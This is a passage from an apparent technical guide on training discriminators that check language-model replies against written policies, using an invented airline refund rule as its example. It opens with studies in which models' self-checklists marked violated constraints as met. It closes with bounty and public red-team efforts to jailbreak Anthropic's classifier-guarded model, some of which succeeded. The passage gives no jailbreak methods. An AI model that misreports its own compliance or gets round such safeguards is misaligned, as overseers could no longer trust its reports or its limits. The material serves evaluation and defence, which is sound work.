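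Those checklists were almost useless as a check. The judge marked 282 constraints as stretched or violated in proposals from the five commercial models. The models included 229 of these in their checklists, marked 223 as met and flagged none. Reminders weren't dependable either. Asking for the constraints again partway through reduced Qwen's rate from 55.4% to 36.0% but left Llama's almost unchanged.

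This supports using a check separate from the generator to compare the output with the rule. The check's input should exclude the generator's claims about its own compliance. Separation isn't enough, however, because a separate judge still missed most of the violations that people found.

### Criteria that shift during grading

Careful wording can't settle every case in advance, because people discover what they want from a rule by applying it. Shankar and colleagues were the first to state this problem clearly for language model outputs, and they called it criteria drift. They had nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests criteria and writes candidate checks while the user grades outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then selects the checks that best match the user's grades.

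Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and they reinterpreted the ones they had. Two participants required the extracted entities to be proper nouns, but after seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough if most were. One of the two also marked some outputs bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, which gave EvalGen labels that the participant didn't believe.

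The study was small, and participants spent at most 40 minutes on the tool, so it can't show how often criteria drift or whether they would settle. Shankar and colleagues doubt they would, because the criteria changed in response to the particular outputs people saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme after reading more of the students' work.

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. Their judgments drifted, they disagreed, and they tended to merge separate criteria into a few overall impressions. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The ratings were only moderately consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical ratings. The average rating rose by 0.44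 points out of 10, but the 95% interval (−0.12 to 1.01) included zero. The study is therefore better evidence that individual ratings are unstable than that standards moved in one direction.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned an idea-selection system to the first round of ratings. Its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in how people rated the unchanged idea. A discriminator trained on one month's labels could also look better or worse because people's grading changed, though judging a research idea is far more open-ended than deciding whether a reply promises a refund. Neither study had people apply a written constraint to the same outputs before and after a long grading session, which would be a closer test.

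### Fixing a version before labelling starts

The airline should therefore let its criteria change during a trial and then freeze them. Two or three people could grade a small batch of real replies, discuss their disagreements and rewrite the policy. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought users should look at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria. After the trial, the airline gives the policy a version number and a start date, and official labelling begins. Every label records the policy version the labeller used.

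Labellers send any case the policy doesn't settle to the policy's owner instead of deciding it themselves. A decision that changes the meaning of a rule creates a new version. Because the rule was split into separate questions earlier, a new definition of "promise" means rechecking only the labels on that question, and the answers about lookups and grounds still stand. To detect unrecorded changes in interpretation, reviewers could grade the same 50 replies every few months, mixed in with new ones. If many verdicts change but the version hasn't, people are reading the rule differently.

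Language models can help draft a revision, but they shouldn't approve it. Asgari and colleagues had models review checklists for ambiguity and gaps without showing them human labels. Starting from the hand-written checks, the models added requirements such as advice on fixing the flaws, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Another checklist included a question, learned from human labels, about whether the report left out any real weakness. Later reviews deleted this question as "vague", and the share of unexpected omissions caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

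Agreement among model judges does not guarantee that they agree with human experts. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the criteria on which five model judges disagreed most. The judges' agreement with each other on news summaries rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

A revision needs a test against human labels. Asgari and colleagues measured what each check contributes by dividing the credit or blame for a failed output equally among the checks that failed it. When three checks fail a report, each gets a third of a point of credit if the report is flawed, or a third of a point of blame if it is correct. A check with high credit and little blame is worth keeping, even if a reviewing model rates its wording as vague. They combined these scores with a test on labelled examples and a ban on deleting checks that came from human labels. This kept quality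 within 5 points of its starting level in 9 of 10 sequences of revisions that would otherwise have drifted.

The airline can run a simple test of this kind before 1 March by applying the old and new versions to the same labelled replies and listing every verdict that changes. Verdicts should change only for refunds promised between 24 and 48 hours after purchase, on bookings with no other grounds for a refund. Any other change means the revision altered something its author didn't intend to alter.

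## Collecting the human judgements

Once the invented airline has frozen a version of its refund policy, people have to apply it to actual replies, and their verdicts become the reference labels. Careful planning matters because a flaw in the collection's design usually means labelling the replies again.

### Who judges and what they see

The airline first has to decide whether it wants its labellers' opinions or only their reading of the policy. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive labelling, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive labelling, in which everyone applies the one belief in the guidelines. Enforcing a policy requires prescriptive labels, so a labeller who thinks the fare rules are harsh should still mark a promise that the policy forbids as a violation.

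Labellers don't have to be experts if the policy is clear. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues recruited native English speakers with degrees through an online platform. Each labeller began with 5 to 10 practice tasks and saw an expert's answer and explanation after each one. The team also planted questions with clear answers and used rule ratings only from labellers who got at least 75% of those questions right. The airline's refund agents would know the fare rules better, but they might fill gaps in the policy from habit, and then nobody would notice them.

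Raters also need to know what they are judging. In the pilot for *PAM* (2025), a method for training filters on custom policies, raters tended to confuse a response's general quality with compliance and to mark responses down for faults in the user's prompt. A labeller at the airline might fail a reply for being curt. To answer "Does the reply promise a refund?", the labeller needs the conversation but not the booking record. A script checks whether the customer was entitled to a refund, and a labeller who sees that they were may excuse the promise.

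The discriminator's score should stay hidden too, because people adjust their judgement to what they have just seen. Before reading a reply, Sparrow's raters said whether it would need evidence from the web. In 7% of cases they said yes but Sparrow gave none, and in about half of those cases they changed their minds after reading the reply. The order of the screens therefore affects the labels, though the raters may have had good reason to reconsider.

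Splitting the policy into factual questions can produce wrong verdicts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label the same thing differently when asked about a fact than when asked whether it breaks a rule based on that fact. A model trained on the factual labels therefore makes errors when used to judge violations. The airline can check for this by asking a few labellers directly, "Does this reply break the policy?", and comparing their answers with the verdicts it computes from the separate questions. A consistent difference would suggest that the policy leaves out something people take into account.

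### Verdicts, comparisons and reasons

A discriminator needs a verdict on each reply to learn what breaks a rule, because a comparison between two replies shows only a preference. Glaese and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement, but many of the people who gave preferences had never done the rule task. The team suspects that these raters sometimes chose rule-breaking replies without realising it. The comparisons were also not especially consistent, as raters agreed 67% of the time when asked for the best of three responses.

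Sparrow's raters chose each verdict from five options, ranging from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The team discarded the "unsure" verdicts and merged the rest into two categories. This makes the training data cleaner but removes the cases most likely to reveal a problem with the rule. *PAM* instead averaged three ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, so an average of 3 could mean that all three raters were unsure or that two of them gave opposite ratings.

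Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, point out that written explanations add a lot of work and may be rationalisations produced after the decision. With less work, the airline could have labellers highlight the words that make the promise, which a colleague can check at a glance, and ask for a written reason only when two people disagree.

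### How many people judge each reply

*PAM*'s annotators spent about five minutes on each item. At that speed, three labels for each of 1,000 replies would take 250 hours. To estimate the benefit of the extra labels, suppose that each of the airline's labellers is as accurate as its hypothetical discriminator, catching 90% of violations and wrongly flagging 3% of acceptable replies, and that the labellers' errors are independent. A random sample of 1,000 replies contains about 20 violations.

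| How labels combine | Violations found, of 20 | Acceptable replies marked, of 980 | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller | 18.0 | 29.4 | 1,000 |
| Two labellers, either is enough | 19.8 | 57.9 | 2,000 |
| Majority of three | 19.4 | 2.6 | 3,000 |
| One labeller, then two more on each reply marked, majority decides | 17.8 | 1.7 | 1,095 |

With a single labeller, most of the replies marked as violations would be acceptable. In one experiment, Glaese and colleagues counted a rule as broken if either of two raters said so. On random replies, this method would produce about three false violations for every real one, but it is less risky on conversations in which people have tried to cause violations. Sending only the marked replies to two more people removes nearly all the false violations and takes about a third of the work of labelling every reply three times, though it can't recover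 violations that the first labeller missed.

In practice, labellers' errors are rarely independent. If all three labellers mistake "you should get your money back" for reassurance, the majority label will be wrong but look certain.

No voting rule settles every dispute. In *ATBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, a third reviewer decided cases on which two reviewers disagreed. In *AgentAuditor* (2025), experts discussed the difficult cases, labelled those that were still unclear "ambiguous", and kept them as useful material for testing behaviour near the boundary. Whichever method the airline chooses, it should store the individual verdicts, since a final label doesn't show whether the vote was 3–0 or 2–1.

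### Which replies to label

Random sampling is the simplest method and the only one whose violation rate needs no correction. Its weakness is that it yields few violations, which makes recall hard to estimate and gives the discriminator little to learn from. If a sample of 1,000 outputs contains 20 violations and the discriminator catches 18, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

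The discriminator's scores can help find more violations. About 38% of the replies it flags are violations, so 1,000 flagged replies would contain about 380. Replies that score near the threshold are also useful to label, because its classifications are least certain there and the labels help determine where the boundary lies.

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used all of these methods for its moderation classifier. The researchers scored a large random batch of real traffic with the latest classifier, then chose some texts at random, some with high scores and some with scores closest to 0.5. To test this, they ran three rounds of training, each time picking about 2,000 texts from 500,000. About 40% of the texts picked this way contained undesired content, compared with 3.4% of texts picked at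 random. Classifiers trained on them also improved more in every category than classifiers trained on the randomly picked texts.

This approach depends on what the current classifier already recognises. A new kind of violation may get a low score, and then only the random part of the sample can catch it. At the invented airline, 1,000 unflagged replies would contain about two violations.

Researchers can collect violations without a classifier by asking people to provoke them. Glaese and colleagues collected 14,576 conversations in which a participant tried to make the agent break a named rule and then recorded whether it had. The share of ratings that reported a violation ranged from 8% for giving legal advice to 41% for claiming feelings or opinions. In a separate experiment with 1,078 conversations, the team gave half the participants a specific rule and told the rest to elicit anything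 harmful. Participants given a specific rule were more likely to get the agent to break it. The others seldom tried to elicit financial advice, even though their instructions listed it. But they found harms that no specific rule covered in at least 19 conversations, which is a reason to leave some probing open-ended.

Glaese and colleagues let participants skip tasks and collected less data on sensitive rules to protect participants' well-being, and Sparrow did worse on the rules with less data. Testing for refund promises doesn't raise the same concern about well-being. The airline could ask testers to claim that another agent had already approved the refund, or to mention a death in the family.

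Finally, the airline can write pairs of replies that differ only in the deciding words. For example, "You can apply, and the refunds team will decide" is acceptable, but "You can apply, and the refunds team will approve it" is a promise. Without such pairs, a discriminator may learn to rely on other words. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could label the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hateful, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing the phrase were hateful. To counter a similar problem, they filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with either a group of people or an object such as a black blanket.

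Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the classifier's score for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, but its score for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. The score summarises precision and recall over all thresholds, with a maximum of 1. A further 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic raised the hate score to 0.843, so the synthetic examples were no substitute for labelling real user text.

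### Reweighting an enriched sample

An enriched sample deliberately contains more violations than ordinary traffic. It is good for training, but it gives the wrong rates if the airline simply counts. To correct this, the airline weights each labelled reply by one divided by its probability of selection, so a reply chosen from a group at a rate of one in 100 counts as 100 replies.

Suppose the invented airline sends 100,000 replies over ten days. It labels one in 10 of the replies the discriminator flagged and one in 100 of the rest.

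| Group | Replies | Labelled | Violations found | Weight | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,740 | 474 | 180 | 10 | 1,800 |
| Not flagged | 95,260 | 953 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

The weighted total is 2,000 violations, or 2% of replies, and recall is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. Without the weights, the violation rate would appear to be 12.8% and recall 98.9%. Uneven sampling can distort precision just as badly. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a reduced test set for detecting illicit transactions, keeps every illicit case and only two legitimate ones for each. A detector that flags everything has 33.3% precision on this set but 0.123% on the full data.

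Weighting removes the bias but not the uncertainty. The estimate of 200 missed violations rests on two replies, and if the labellers had found four, estimated recall would have dropped to 82%. Dividing replies into more groups by score and labelling some from each helps reduce this uncertainty. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, taking 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. Over 1,000 repetitions, the weighted estimates of recall averaged 0.951, against a true value of 0.950, and varied less than half as much as estimates from random samples.

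Hand-written pairs and conversations from probing can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows how often customers would produce them. The airline should leave them out when it estimates rates.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two labellers can agree on most replies simply because most replies are acceptable. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Here are invented verdicts by two raters on 100 replies:

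| | Rater B: violation | Rater B: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: violation | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Rater A: acceptable | 4 | 84 | 88 |
| Total | 12 | 88 | 100 |

They agree on 92 replies, so observed agreement is P_o = 0.92. Each rater marks 12% of replies as violations. If they did so independently of each other, they would both say "violation" on 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44% of replies and both say "acceptable" on 0.88 × 0.88 = 77.44%. Chance agreement is therefore P_e = 0.789, and

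κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.92 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) ≈ 0.62

Raw agreement of 92% sounds excellent, but each rater confirmed only 8 of the other's 12 violations.

Kappa also depends on how common violations are, a concern that *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* reviews. With the same eight disagreements, split evenly as before, kappa rises to 0.84 if both raters say "violation" on 46 replies and "acceptable" on another 46. It falls to 0.29 if they agree on only two violations and 90 acceptable replies. The airline therefore can't compare a kappa from an enriched sample with one from random replies. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* presents a deeper objection, that kappa's chance correction treats raters as if they were always guessing, which can make kappa misleading when one category is rare. Reporting the whole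 table along with kappa is safest.

### Carelessness, vague rules and differing values

A low kappa indicates disagreement but not its cause. Oesterling and colleagues separate three causes that call for different remedies: people misunderstand the task or make mistakes in doing it, the policy is ambiguous, or people hold different values.

One study used a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 chatbot conversations. For each rater, it fitted a short set of rules that predicts from a conversation's content when that person will call the chatbot's response unsafe, then compared these rules with ones fitted to experts' labels. When five language models acted as raters in tests, such rules reproduced only 71% to 83% of the labels, so the rules are better for finding patterns worth checking than for explaining anyone's reasoning.

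Some raters misunderstood the task and labelled a response unsafe whenever the user had behaved badly, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Clearer instructions, practice with feedback and test questions with known answers would correct this mistake, as well as carelessness, but rewriting the policy would not.

Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered both safe, but the policy didn't make this clear. In such cases, somebody has to decide and write the decision down. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on borderline cases and on texts where labellers and auditors disagreed, then added definitions and examples to the instructions. More specific rules also help. Pairs of Sparrow's raters agreed more when judging whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule (Krippendorff's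 alpha of 0.53) than when judging whether it broke a general ban on harm (0.37).

Raters can disagree because their values differ, even when they are all careful and the wording is clear. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts chosen partly because people disagree about them. Raters' education and past experience of toxic content helped explain which prompts they judged harmful. Expertise doesn't remove such differences. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) traces disagreement among expert raters to different clinical philosophies, which averaging their scores can't reconcile.

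A majority vote on such cases favours whichever view is more common among the labellers. It would be better for someone with the authority to choose the standard openly, or for the product to keep several standards. In *NANO*, Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) kept separate standards by training a model for each of two people on 64 of that person's ratings, such as how well a sentence described a "very awesome" hotel. The airline can do something similar for corporate clients with their own instructions. For ordinary customers it needs one refund policy, so the legal department sets the policy and the labellers apply it.

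The old replies that the airline mixes in to detect drift can also help it tell these causes apart. A labeller who reverses an earlier verdict when the others don't was probably careless at least once. If two labellers each repeat their verdict but disagree over the same phrase, the wording is more likely the cause, and rewriting it should resolve the disagreement. If they agree on what the policy means and still object to it, the dispute is about values. Disputes about wording and values are often hard to separate, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a rule can mean choosing between values.

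One set of disagreements can also have several causes. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) examines 33 responses that a person and an automated judge had labelled differently. Many involved unclear boundaries, such as a response that gave instructions for hanging a picture and only then asked about the wall. But the person had also mistakenly labelled an explanation about toy cars a refusal, and the judge had made the same mistake with a joke.

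### Labels written by a model and audited by people

Many builders now have a language model write the labels and people check some of them, as Hoover and colleagues did for DynaGuard. The value of this check depends on its design, starting with whether the checker sees the model's label.

In *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from US rulemaking documents, the auditor saw each label and upheld 97 of the 102 that could be decided. The paper rightly calls this verification rather than blind re-annotation, since a plausible label is easy to accept. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) hid the labels from its annotator, who agreed with 93 of 100 randomly chosen labels (kappa 0.85) but with only 15 of 25 from categories the researchers had targeted for extra checking. The judging model had reported high confidence in every label the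 annotator checked, including the wrong ones, so the researchers could not have used its confidence to find the errors.

Simple labels need fewer corrections than detailed ones. Reviewers for *ATBench* went through all 1,000 cases, with the labels in view, and changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe verdicts. They changed 165 of the finer labels, which record the source of the risk, the type of failure and the harm. A builder who wants a model to identify which part of a policy a reply broke should therefore expect to correct more of its labels.

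*BabelSafe* (2026) based its labels on agreement among five strong models. Ten human annotators judged each item, and they matched these labels 81.6% of the time on average. Specialised safety judges may also disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.47 and 0.48 for some pairs.

*ProofVerifier* (2026) trains a model to check mathematical proofs. It keeps a label for training only if the labelling models are unanimous, which discards the contested cases, and people then audit the data one slice at a time. A test limited to unanimous cases would be too easy, so the test set sensibly includes proofs on which the models disagreed, and people labelled every one twice.

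It also helps to measure how well two people agree on the same items. In *IndicSafe* (2026), people checked 3,000 of GPT-4o's safety labels, and the average kappa was 0.64. The paper suggests that many of the differences were borderline, but the support for this is weak, since giving partial credit for near misses raised kappa only to 0.67. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) has a better baseline, which is the agreement between two of its authors. Their kappa was 0.66 with each other, and 0.70 and 0.59 with Gemini 3 Flash, so the model agreed with each author about as well as they agreed with each other.

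However, it often mislabelled corrections of the user as validation, so its count of corrections was too low. Switching to a different labelling model changed three to five times as many labels as showing the model four times as much of the conversation did. The airline should record which model wrote each label and run a new audit after an upgrade, as it would after a change of labelling staff.

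At a low base rate, the audit has to concentrate on false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the relation for a model with recall r and false-alarm rate f, when the true violation rate is θ:

measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ)

If the invented airline used its discriminator to label random replies, the measured rate would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.03 × 98% = 4.74%, more than double the true 2%. Solving for θ gives (measured rate − f) / (r − f), which recovers the 2%. But if an audit wrongly put the false-alarm rate at 4% instead of 3%, the corrected figure would be 0.9%. Auditors therefore have to read many acceptable replies to measure f closely enough. When the measured rate suddenly rises, in the paper's method the model relabels the same items, and the violations that most influence the estimate go to experts before the rise is accepted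 as real.

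## Training the discriminator

Once the invented airline has its reference labels, it can train a model to predict the verdict on unlabelled replies. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce a loss, a formula whose value is high when predictions are bad. The loss determines what kind of human judgement the model can learn from, while whether the model can follow a rule that changes after training depends on its input.

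### Three designs and their losses

The simplest design is a classifier for one fixed rule. It receives a text x and estimates the probability p that x breaks the rule. If y is 1 for a violation and 0 for an acceptable text, the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

If a reply promises a forbidden refund, an estimate of 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11 and an estimate of 0.01 produces a loss of 4.61, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The formula doesn't contain the rule, so the classifier learns it only from the labels. When the rule changes, people have to correct the labels and retrain the classifier.

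A scorer trained on human comparisons gives each text a score s(x). It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, the same assumption that Christiano and colleagues made about pairs of video clips. When a person prefers A to B, the loss is

loss = −log σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The loss is 0.13 if A scores 2 points higher than B and 2.13 if A scores 2 points lower. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. The airline could train such a scorer by asking which of two replies comes closer to promising a refund, but it would still need some yes-or-no verdicts to decide what score counts as a promise. Comparisons are more useful for matters of degree, such as tone.

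A rule-reading discriminator receives the rules r along with the text, and its loss is

loss = −log P(y | r, x)

The loss is cross-entropy with the rules added to the input. The training data has to contain many different rules, because if every example came with the same refund policy, the discriminator could ignore it and do just as well. When the same reply violates one policy but is acceptable under another, the discriminator can label both cases correctly only by using the policy.

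| Change | Fixed-rule classifier | Comparison scorer | Rule-reading discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule with each request | Can't follow it | Can't follow it | Reads the new rule |
| Revision on a set date | Relabel and retrain | Compare again and retrain | Edit the policy |
| New reading of the same words | Relabel and retrain | Compare again and retrain | Write the new reading into the policy |
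| Verdict depends on earlier steps | Include them in the input | Include them in the input | Include them in the input |

The last column describes what the design allows. A trained model may still return the old verdict after someone edits the policy, so the airline has to test for that separately.

### A preference learned in four rounds

Fan and colleagues built NANO for cases where the constraint is a taste that nobody has put into words. GPT-2, a small language model with 355 million parameters, completes a prompt, such as one about an awesome hotel, and a person rates each completion from 1 to 5. The ratings train both the generator and a critic, which serves as the discriminator, and the two together produce the next batch. NANO used four rounds of 16 sentences to learn one person's taste.

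NANO learns from ratings, so it doesn't use the Bradley–Terry loss. For a single-attribute goal, the critic treats a rating as a series of yes-or-no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on. A rating of 4 becomes yes, yes, yes, no, and the loss adds up the cross-entropy for the four answers. If the critic mistakes a 4 for a 5, it gets one answer wrong, but if it mistakes a 4 for a 1, it gets three wrong.

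The generator also learns from sentences that people disliked. Simply lowering the probability of the words in those sentences tended to ruin its fluency, so Fan and colleagues trained it towards the other words it might have chosen, keeping those words' relative probabilities the same. In a test on political text with eight ratings in each of three rounds, 98% of the full system's sentences were on topic. The figure was 79% without this method for disliked sentences, 23% without the critic and 20% when only the critic learned.

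Two people trained separate models with the same instructions. On the hotel prompt, the first person's average rating was 2.63 for the untrained model, 4.34 for their own model and 3.76 for the other person's. The second person's averages were 2.69, 4.92 and 4.54, respectively. Each person rated their own model highest, but the other person's model achieved most of the same improvement, so the models mainly learned something the two people had in common.

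With 88 labels for positive sentiment, accuracy was 94% when people spread the labelling over several rounds, but 55% when they did it all in one. Later batches contain more good examples because the generator has improved. Similarly, the airline's search would find more violations as its discriminator improves.

Fan and colleagues also gave people five minutes either to describe their preferences in a prompt or to rate sentences. Descriptions alone gave 51.5% accuracy. Compared with that, ratings alone gave 7.3 points more, and the two together gave 14.5 points more. The study used GPT-2, which is poor at following written instructions, so a current model would probably gain more from the description. The evidence on personal taste comes from only two people.

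NANO can adapt to changed preferences after a few dozen new ratings, so it suits constraints that people reinterpret. But the ratings don't record what changed, so nobody could look up the new standard or apply it to a different prompt. The generator and the critic also learn from the same ratings, so the critic is a poor independent check on the generator.

### DynaGuard's rules and labels

For DynaGuard, Hoover and colleagues spent most of the human effort on rules. The writers of the first 500 or so rules worked from 25 general topics, such as returns and discounts, and a list of 204 industries. One rule allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. Software then combined all 5,000 rules into policies. A policy typically has three or four rules, though a few have more than 80. A model paraphrased the rules to vary the wording across policies, which produced 40,000 distinct policies.

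For each policy, small language models wrote a conversation in which an assistant either complied or broke a rule. In some, the user tried to talk the assistant into a violation. GPT-4o then judged each conversation against one rule at a time, because general-purpose models are most accurate that way. A conversation failed if it broke any rule. DynaGuard learns from these labels but has to judge a conversation against the whole policy at once, which is harder.

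The eight worked examples in the labelling prompt settled some policy questions. In one, a rule applies only to enterprise customers, and the conversation doesn't show what kind of customer is asking. This case is labelled "not violated" and rated as completely ambiguous. The invented airline would probably want a person to decide a case like this, but if it reused this training data, its discriminator would learn to let the reply through.

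Hoover and colleagues refined the labelling in four rounds, checking 40 conversations in each, until people agreed with at least 90% of the labels. For the final audit, they chose 743 conversations that were harder than usual, with a median of 10 rules each. The three annotators agreed with 92.6% of the labels and disputed about 55. Only one annotator read each conversation, so the kappa of 0.85 doesn't show whether the three would have agreed with one another. The paper compares this kappa favourably with one of 0.72 for WildGuard, an earlier safety dataset, but the WildGuard figure uses a different version of kappa and comes from a different labelling task.

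People wrote only about a tenth of the rules used to train DynaGuard. Models generated the conversations and verdicts, and the audit covered 1.2% of the 61,500 training examples. If GPT-4o consistently misapplied a type of rule, DynaGuard would learn the same error unless the audit caught it.

People were more closely involved in making the test set of 543 conversations. They described each scenario and how the assistant broke or kept the policy, used a model to help write the dialogue, and labelled the results by hand. None of the test rules appear in the training data. Several people labelled a sample of 25 conversations, and they agreed with each other on all 25 and with the official label on 24.

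### DynaGuard's training and results

DynaGuard starts from Qwen3, a family of open language models, in versions with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Supervised training used 40,000 of the new examples and 40,000 from four existing safety datasets, whose labels Hoover and colleagues turned into rules such as a ban on harmful content. In a third of the examples, the model also learned to write its reasoning t before the verdict, with the loss −log P(t, y | r, x). The model can therefore reason first or answer immediately.

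Reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples came next, using a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same case, and each receives a reward R. Its advantage is

A = (R − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each step and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy. Suppose a correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and three of four answers are correct. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.58, and the wrong one has −1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the case provides no training signal.

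The results below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The airline's hypothetical discriminator, with precision of 38% and recall of 90%, would score 53%.

| Discriminator | Custom policies | Average of six safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning first | 73.1% | 81.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B, immediate verdict | 72.5% | 79.6% |
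| DynaGuard-1.7B | 65.2% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 60.7% | 68.8% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 22.0% | 81.5% |
| WildGuard | 20.9% | 80.0% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 13.1% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner and WildGuard do about as well as DynaGuard on ordinary safety tests but far worse on custom policies. They learned fixed categories of harm, so this result is a reason not to rely on them to check refund promises, but it doesn't show that they are badly made. LlamaGuard3 received each policy as one additional category of unsafe content, which may have made its task harder. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from 2024, came within three points of DynaGuard with no special training. With only 543 cases, a gap of that size could easily be partly due to chance.

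In experiments on the 4-billion-parameter model, the variety of rules in the training data mattered far more for custom policies than reinforcement learning did. The model's F1 score on custom policies was 26.7% before training, 33.3% after training on safety data alone, and 75.9% after supervised training on 40,000 of the new examples without reasoning. Adding reasoning and reinforcement learning left that score almost unchanged, at 75.4%, but raised the score on WildGuard's safety test from 53.2% to 68.0%.

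DynaGuard-8B had an error rate of 1.4% on industry-specific policies, but 73.4% on cases that required factual knowledge, 60.7% on those with multi-clause rules and 53.4% on those that involved counting. A refund policy with exceptions has several clauses, so the airline has another reason to leave dates and bookings to scripts. DynaGuard can also explain a violation, and the generator can use the explanation to revise its reply.

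OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard follows the same design and comes in two sizes, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025). The company's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* tests both models with several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every verdict is right. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% by that standard and GPT-5 scored 43.2%. The standard is strict because one wrong verdict fails the whole case. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that got 86% of individual verdicts right would pass only 47% of cases.

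According to TechInformed, OpenAI also acknowledges that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and that reasoning may take too much time and computing power to run on everything. An airline whose refund rule rarely changes might therefore prefer a fixed-rule classifier.

### Written rules that generate the training examples

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found another way to update a classifier without collecting new labels by hand. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content a system should permit or block. The paper focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and its list permits explaining school chemistry, for example.

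A language model wrote requests and answers for each category, and the category determined each example's label. The team had these examples translated and paraphrased, and added harmless text from contractors. When the constitution changes, developers generate new examples and retrain. This takes longer than editing the policy of a rule-reading discriminator, but much less time than recruiting people to relabel everything.

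The permitted list matters as much as the blocked one, because it teaches the classifier what not to block. The airline could permit explanations of how to apply for a refund and block assurances that the money is coming. It would still need to test the classifier on real replies, since Markov and colleagues found that synthetic examples couldn't replace real user text.

One classifier checks the user's request and another checks the answer as the generator writes it. The second one estimates, after every token (a word or part of a word), whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. Its loss is

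loss = λ · L_next + Σ L_CE(y, p_k)

Here p_k is the estimate after k tokens, y is the label for the complete answer, and L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, summed over every position. L_next is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which keeps the classifier close to a working language model, and λ sets its weight. During training, p_k gradually changes from the current estimate to the highest one so far. This matches how the system works in use, because once an estimate crosses the threshold and the answer stops, a lower estimate later can't restart it.

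### What people found when they tested it

After training a prototype, Anthropic offered people up to $15,000 to defeat it by getting answers to ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made attacks much easier to block than they would be for a system people could use.

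Sharma and colleagues then lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, this version refused 19 more than the unguarded model, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports wasn't statistically significant. It also needed 23.7% more computing power. In automated tests, the model refused over 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them.

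The public had more success in a week-long demonstration, in which 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get past a guarded model on eight questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants eventually did, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a method that worked on every question. The automated results had not indicated when this would happen or how much effort it would take.

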